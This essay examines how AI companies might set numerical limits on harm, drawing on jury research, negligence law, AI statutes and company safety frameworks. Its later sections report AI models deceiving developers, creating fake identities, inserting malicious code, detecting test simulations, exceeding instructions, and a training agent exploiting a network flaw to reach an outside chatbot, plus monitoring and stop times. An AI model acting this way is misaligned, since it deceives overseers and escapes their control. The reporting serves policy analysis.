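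The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In an experiment that he and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a child's transplant or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of the manager if he deliberated at length, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him for taking his time.

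An AI company often faces both kinds of trade-off. A stricter limit on dangerous medical answers may save some users and harm others who get no help. Jurors would see a tragic trade-off if the company's memo compared those two groups, and a taboo one if it compared injured users with lost subscriptions. Feigenson similarly argues that jurors have more reason to be angry with a car maker if they think a precaution would only have reduced profits than if they know it might have made the car less safe in some other way.

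Feigenson also notes that we usually blame people more for harm they cause knowingly than for harm they cause by accident. A company that sells millions of products fits both descriptions, because it intends no particular injury but knows that some will happen. The same is true of a company whose assistant answers a billion queries a day.

### The negligence test

American negligence law often requires the same comparison that the mock jurors punished. The best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the resulting loss. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

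B < P × L

In another of Viscusi's experiments, an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. In one version, the door had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $15,000 loss. In another, it had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1.5 billion loss, including 290 deaths. The expected loss (P × L) was $1,500 in every version, less than the price of the repair, so by Hand's formula the airline was not negligent, let alone reckless. Yet 84% of participants awarded punitive damages. Among a group of judges who read the same cases, about 30% awarded them overall, and 69% did in the version with 290 deaths.

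Viscusi sees this as evidence that jurors handle risk badly. Feigenson suggests instead that jurors expect a company to take every reasonably practicable precaution unless the cost is out of proportion to the risk. A cost of $2,000 is hardly out of proportion to an expected loss of $1,500. British regulators impose a similar duty on nuclear plants, so the participants may have been applying a respectable rule that differs from Hand's.

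A company's risk analysis may help it defend against a negligence claim by showing the jury that it weighed a precaution fairly. But the analysis also shows that the company knew of the danger, which is one of the standard reasons for awarding punitive damages. A company that does no analysis leaves less evidence to support punitive damages, but it also gives up some of its best evidence that it was not negligent.

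Avoiding the analysis helps a company only if, without it, the company could deny knowing about the risk. OpenAI has already published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, so it could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk to them. A stated limit would also show how much harm the company was prepared to tolerate.

### The budget that nobody writes down

Viscusi thinks General Motors learned from large verdicts to avoid discussing safety problems. The company gave employees a list of words to keep out of memos and reports, including "defect", "problem" and "safety". In 2007 it considered recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn the car off while it was moving. It assumed a recall would cost about $100 million, but Viscusi found no evidence that anyone estimated how many lives it would save.

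General Motors later attributed 124 deaths to the switch. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $9.2 million per life, preventing them would have been worth about $1.14 billion, more than 11 times the cost of the recall. If the company had known the final toll, its refusal to spend $100 million would have implied a value of about $800,000 per life. But it didn't know the toll, and nobody had written down an estimate that an engineer or regulator could challenge.

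This case supports the more general claim in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (Viscusi, 2000) that society has to make decisions that put at least an implicit value on life. It is weaker evidence that lawsuits caused the silence, since General Motors' own investigation didn't explain how its safety culture had developed. The silence didn't protect the company from penalties either, because the regulator fined it $35 million for failing to report the defect.

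Viscusi proposes a legal protection for companies that use the government's value of life in these analyses. If a precaution cost more than its benefits were worth, the company would not be negligent for omitting it, and an injured person's lawyers could not show the analysis to the jury. The protection would not apply if the company omitted a precaution that was worth its cost. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) adds that the government's figure may be only a minimum for deaths caused by defects.

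For an AI company, this protection would depend heavily on the company's own estimate of P, the probability of harm. If the company underestimated P by a factor of ten, a worthwhile filter could seem too expensive. Courts should therefore offer this protection only if an independent expert has checked the estimate.

### Does a budget license harm?

A risk budget doesn't have to be a legal defense, though some people would object, even if no jury ever saw it, that a limit of 100 serious harms a month can look like permission to cause 100. In the Pinto case, Gray's family won compensation under strict liability, which makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Under that rule, an AI company would owe compensation to the 40th victim as much as to the 101st. The limit would only determine when the company had to do more, such as withdraw a model.

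Compensation won't satisfy someone who believes that no company may knowingly accept a death. Leaving out the number doesn't answer this objection either, because a company that runs the same assistant without a stated limit accepts the same deaths. The objection is therefore to running the assistant at all.

A budget may also reward narrow definitions of harm. A company could count answers that recommend a fatal dose of a drug but not answers that fail to warn a user who already plans to take one. Companies may play down harm even without a budget, as General Motors' list of words shows. If the company publishes its definition, outsiders can at least notice omissions and changes. An auditor could also grade a sample of the excluded answers and report any serious harm.

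The people who set the limit may profit from a loose one. At Ford, managers chose whether to spend $15.30 on a safer tank, and their customers bore the risk. Viscusi would reduce this conflict by using the value people place on their own safety. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and would pay $900 each to remove it, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

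This method takes the value from the people at risk, but works well only if they understand the risk. It also gives lower values where people are poorer. The median estimate for India is about $1.4 million, a fifth of the $7 million for the United States. An AI company that used local values would spend five times as much to prevent an American user's death as an Indian user's. Using one value for everyone and letting outsiders help set the limit, as Abbas and colleagues propose, would be fairer.

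### A cap, a price and a duty before a jury

Viscusi's experiments tested how jurors react when a company puts a dollar value on human life. A document that does this is probably the most dangerous kind for a company in court, because it places a dollar figure beside a death and gives jurors a starting point for the award.

A cap on harmful answers can be written without a dollar figure or any mention of revenue, but it still shows that the company expected victims. If the service gives a billion answers a day, a lawyer can easily restate a cap of one harmful answer per million as 1,000 harmful answers a day. If the company exceeded the cap and did nothing, the lawyer could also show that it had ignored its own rule. The company's best defense would be to show that it stayed within the cap, that outsiders approved the cap, and that a stricter one would have left more people without help they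 needed.

A company with a duty to keep reducing risk builds up a long record of precautions, with its reasons for each one it rejected. Most of this record would be evidence of care, but a single cheap precaution rejected for a bad reason could be as damaging as the $15.30 in the Pinto case. The British duty allows fewer such rejections. Its gross disproportion test would have required the airline in Viscusi's experiment to repair the cargo door.

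A cap combined with this duty would therefore probably be easier to defend than a price. Researchers could test this by describing the same injury to several mock juries and showing each a different kind of document. Each jury would hear arguments from both sides and then deliberate.

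## What AI laws and company frameworks require

No major AI law yet requires a company to set a numerical limit on the harm it accepts, and juries may punish a company that writes one down. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). A company that signs the code defines measurable tiers for the main systemic risks and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It bases the tiers on what a model can do and, optionally, on estimates of risk. The company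 sends this explanation to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

The Code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Most everyday harms fall outside these four. A signatory must still report a serious incident within ten days if its model was involved in even one death, but this duty doesn't limit how many deaths may occur.

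California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to recognize dangerous capabilities. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

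New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

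The state laws also target catastrophes, so a company could comply with all of them without measuring how often its assistant gives dangerous medical advice. Even for catastrophes, the Illinois auditors will have no legal limit to compare a company's risk with. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", an auditor can check whether its staff followed the procedure, but not whether the risk stayed within a limit.

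### OpenAI's severity line

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It covers systemic risks, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident.

OpenAI's definition determines which harms count, but not how likely they are allowed to be. Two companies could adopt it word for word and still accept very different risks. If one accepts a 1-in-100 chance per year of an incident that kills 100 people, it should expect an average of one death a year. If the other accepts only a one-in-a-million chance per year of the same incident, it should expect an average of one death every 10,000 years.

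A threshold based on single incidents also misses harm that happens to one person at a time, such as harm from bad answers to users in distress. An assistant that contributed to one death every day, each in a separate incident, would contribute to 365 deaths a year without ever reaching the threshold.

OpenAI does estimate both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, it doesn't deploy the model without more safeguards. But it doesn't state what probability would be too high. Of the eight things that a complete budget has to settle, the framework covers about half:

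| Part of a budget | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Severity | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident |
| Denominator | None |
| Period | None |
| Limit | "Acceptable levels", with no number |
| Measurement | Tests of capabilities, outside experts and "holistic judgment" |
| Who sets it | OpenAI |
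| Response to a breach | No deployment without more safeguards |

OpenAI sorts models into tiers instead of setting a limit. For biological and chemical weapons, a model in the second tier gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a model in the third might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, and it regards a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better there than testing beforehand.

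For each model, OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. In the same document, it could state the highest probability of harm it would accept.

### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards that meet this standard during development.

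GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained in September 2026 that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards because it had reached the Critical threshold, but the threshold set no limit on how many successful attacks those safeguards could let through.

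Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plans had similar gaps, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares them with OpenAI's. Neither plan required the company to show that the chance of harm was below a stated figure. For models that might pursue goals of their own, Anthropic promised to explain how it had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels" and to take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds, which are test results that warn of a dangerous capability. When a model reached one, internal councils would review and approve a response plan.

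*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, finds that companies use capability thresholds where established risk management would use acceptance criteria. Companies also judge "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, against inconsistent baselines. For example, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices seeking biological or chemical weapons with the tools available in 2021, but its lowest cyberattack tier uses a baseline of publicly available resources, which improve every year.

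A company's judgment of how much risk a new model adds can depend on the baseline it uses. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000, and each new model raises the chance by 10% from its level under the previous model. After ten models, the chance is about 2.6 in 1,000. A company that compares the tenth model with the ninth finds an increase of 10%, while one that compares it with the situation before the first model finds an increase of 159%.

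Competition gives companies more reason to measure risk against a moving baseline. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing only its own would reduce risk very little, even though withdrawing both would reduce it a lot. A limit on the total risk from all models would address this problem, but no single company can enforce one.

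### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that a company decide how much risk is too much, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They argue that a model's capabilities are a better guide to danger than the computing power used in training, though computing power is easy to measure. Risk is what matters in the end, but they consider present estimates of it unreliable.

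A company needs a risk model to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. The risk model traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm. Suppose the company decides that its assistant may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. It estimates that 50 people a year seriously try to carry one out, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. If all 50 use the assistant, it may add at most 2 in 100,000 to each person's chance. The assistant therefore reaches the capability threshold when it would triple a novice's chance of success. Above that threshold, the company needs safeguards that keep the increase within the limit.

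Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung see several advantages in starting from risk. A company can allocate its safety effort consistently across different dangers, and it has to act on its risk estimates. It can also replace a safeguard when a better one appears, because it has committed to a level of risk rather than a particular safeguard. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds indirectly, to determine which safety measures are adequate.

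But the result depends on how accurate the risk model is. If 500 people a year tried to carry out an attack instead of 50, the same limit would allow the assistant to raise each person's chance of success by only 20%, and nobody knows the true number. The company also has to decide how to weigh the benefits of a general-purpose system against its harms, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be when all these figures are uncertain. The paper therefore recommends that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds but not be the only basis for them.

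A limit on common harms needs no risk model, because the company can count bad answers directly.

Some researchers and companies prefer a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case still needs a definition of "acceptably safe", which a risk budget could supply.

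### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorized behavior.

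OpenAI therefore had some standard for deception and overstepping, and it enforced that standard despite the commercial drawbacks. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The news also came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers. This is good evidence that a company can stop a release without a published number.

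However, the bar itself does not appear to be public. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists deception among the abilities that place a model in a higher tier, but it sets no limit on how often a model may deceive users. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rulebook after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a section on "blocker deception". But without knowing the earlier bar, outsiders can't tell whether the new model met the one GPT-6.1 had missed or a lower one.

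A published limit would also have to specify the test used to measure compliance. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But Jackson describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects.

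The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the institute's result harder to interpret. Still, a company whose limit referred only to its own test could have reported full compliance. Even on that test, a 0% rate in a limited number of trials doesn't mean the model never oversteps.

### Response times in OpenAI's November account

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards during training, internal use and public release. The figures reported from it concern how OpenAI responds to problems, not how much harm it tolerates. The most specific is that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

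That limit is easy to check, but it covers only the last step. On September 20, an AI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. A limit on the total time from the start of such behavior to the stop would show more about the danger than the 35 seconds do.

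A budget for harm to users could include a similar limit on how long a company may take to withdraw a faulty update.

### Who should set and check a limit

The company knows the most about its system but also gains the most from a loose limit. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but says leaving such decisions to any private company is "negligent and naive". The best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and OpenAI's rivals may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

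OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI says it will also develop standards with other leading companies, with or without government support. Companies can agree on common definitions and tests faster than legislators can, and shared tests would make their results easier to compare. But an industry body shares its members' interest in loose limits.

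Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk limits. A limit on catastrophic risk affects people who never use the service and can't avoid the risk by choosing another product, like the neighbors of a nuclear plant. Regulators can also consult the public before they decide, as US nuclear regulators did. In other industries, regulators have set stricter limits to protect vulnerable people. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could set a lower limit on the rate of bad answers for teenagers than for adults.

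A regulator would struggle to set every threshold for everyday harms. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often knows its own users better than the developer does. A pharmacy's assistant needs a strict limit on wrong doses, while a shop's assistant mainly needs to avoid misstating prices and return policies. Amazon advises customers who build on its AI services to record their threshold decisions, which lets a later reviewer see what the customer knew when it chose a threshold. The record would be most useful if it included the expected rates of harmful answers and false refusals at the threshold the customer chose and at those it rejected.

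Customers should be free to tighten a limit but not to loosen one that protects other people. A firm that sells an assistant to chemists might reasonably want fewer refusals, but the victims of a poisoning would have had no say in that choice.

Whoever sets the risk budget should not also check whether the company kept to it. An outside auditor needs a random sample of real conversations and the right to regrade them, because public data give only rough estimates. The regulator should choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, since an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois will have annual audits from 2028. If it also required companies to publish numerical limits for a few well-defined harms, the auditors could check whether companies had stayed within them.
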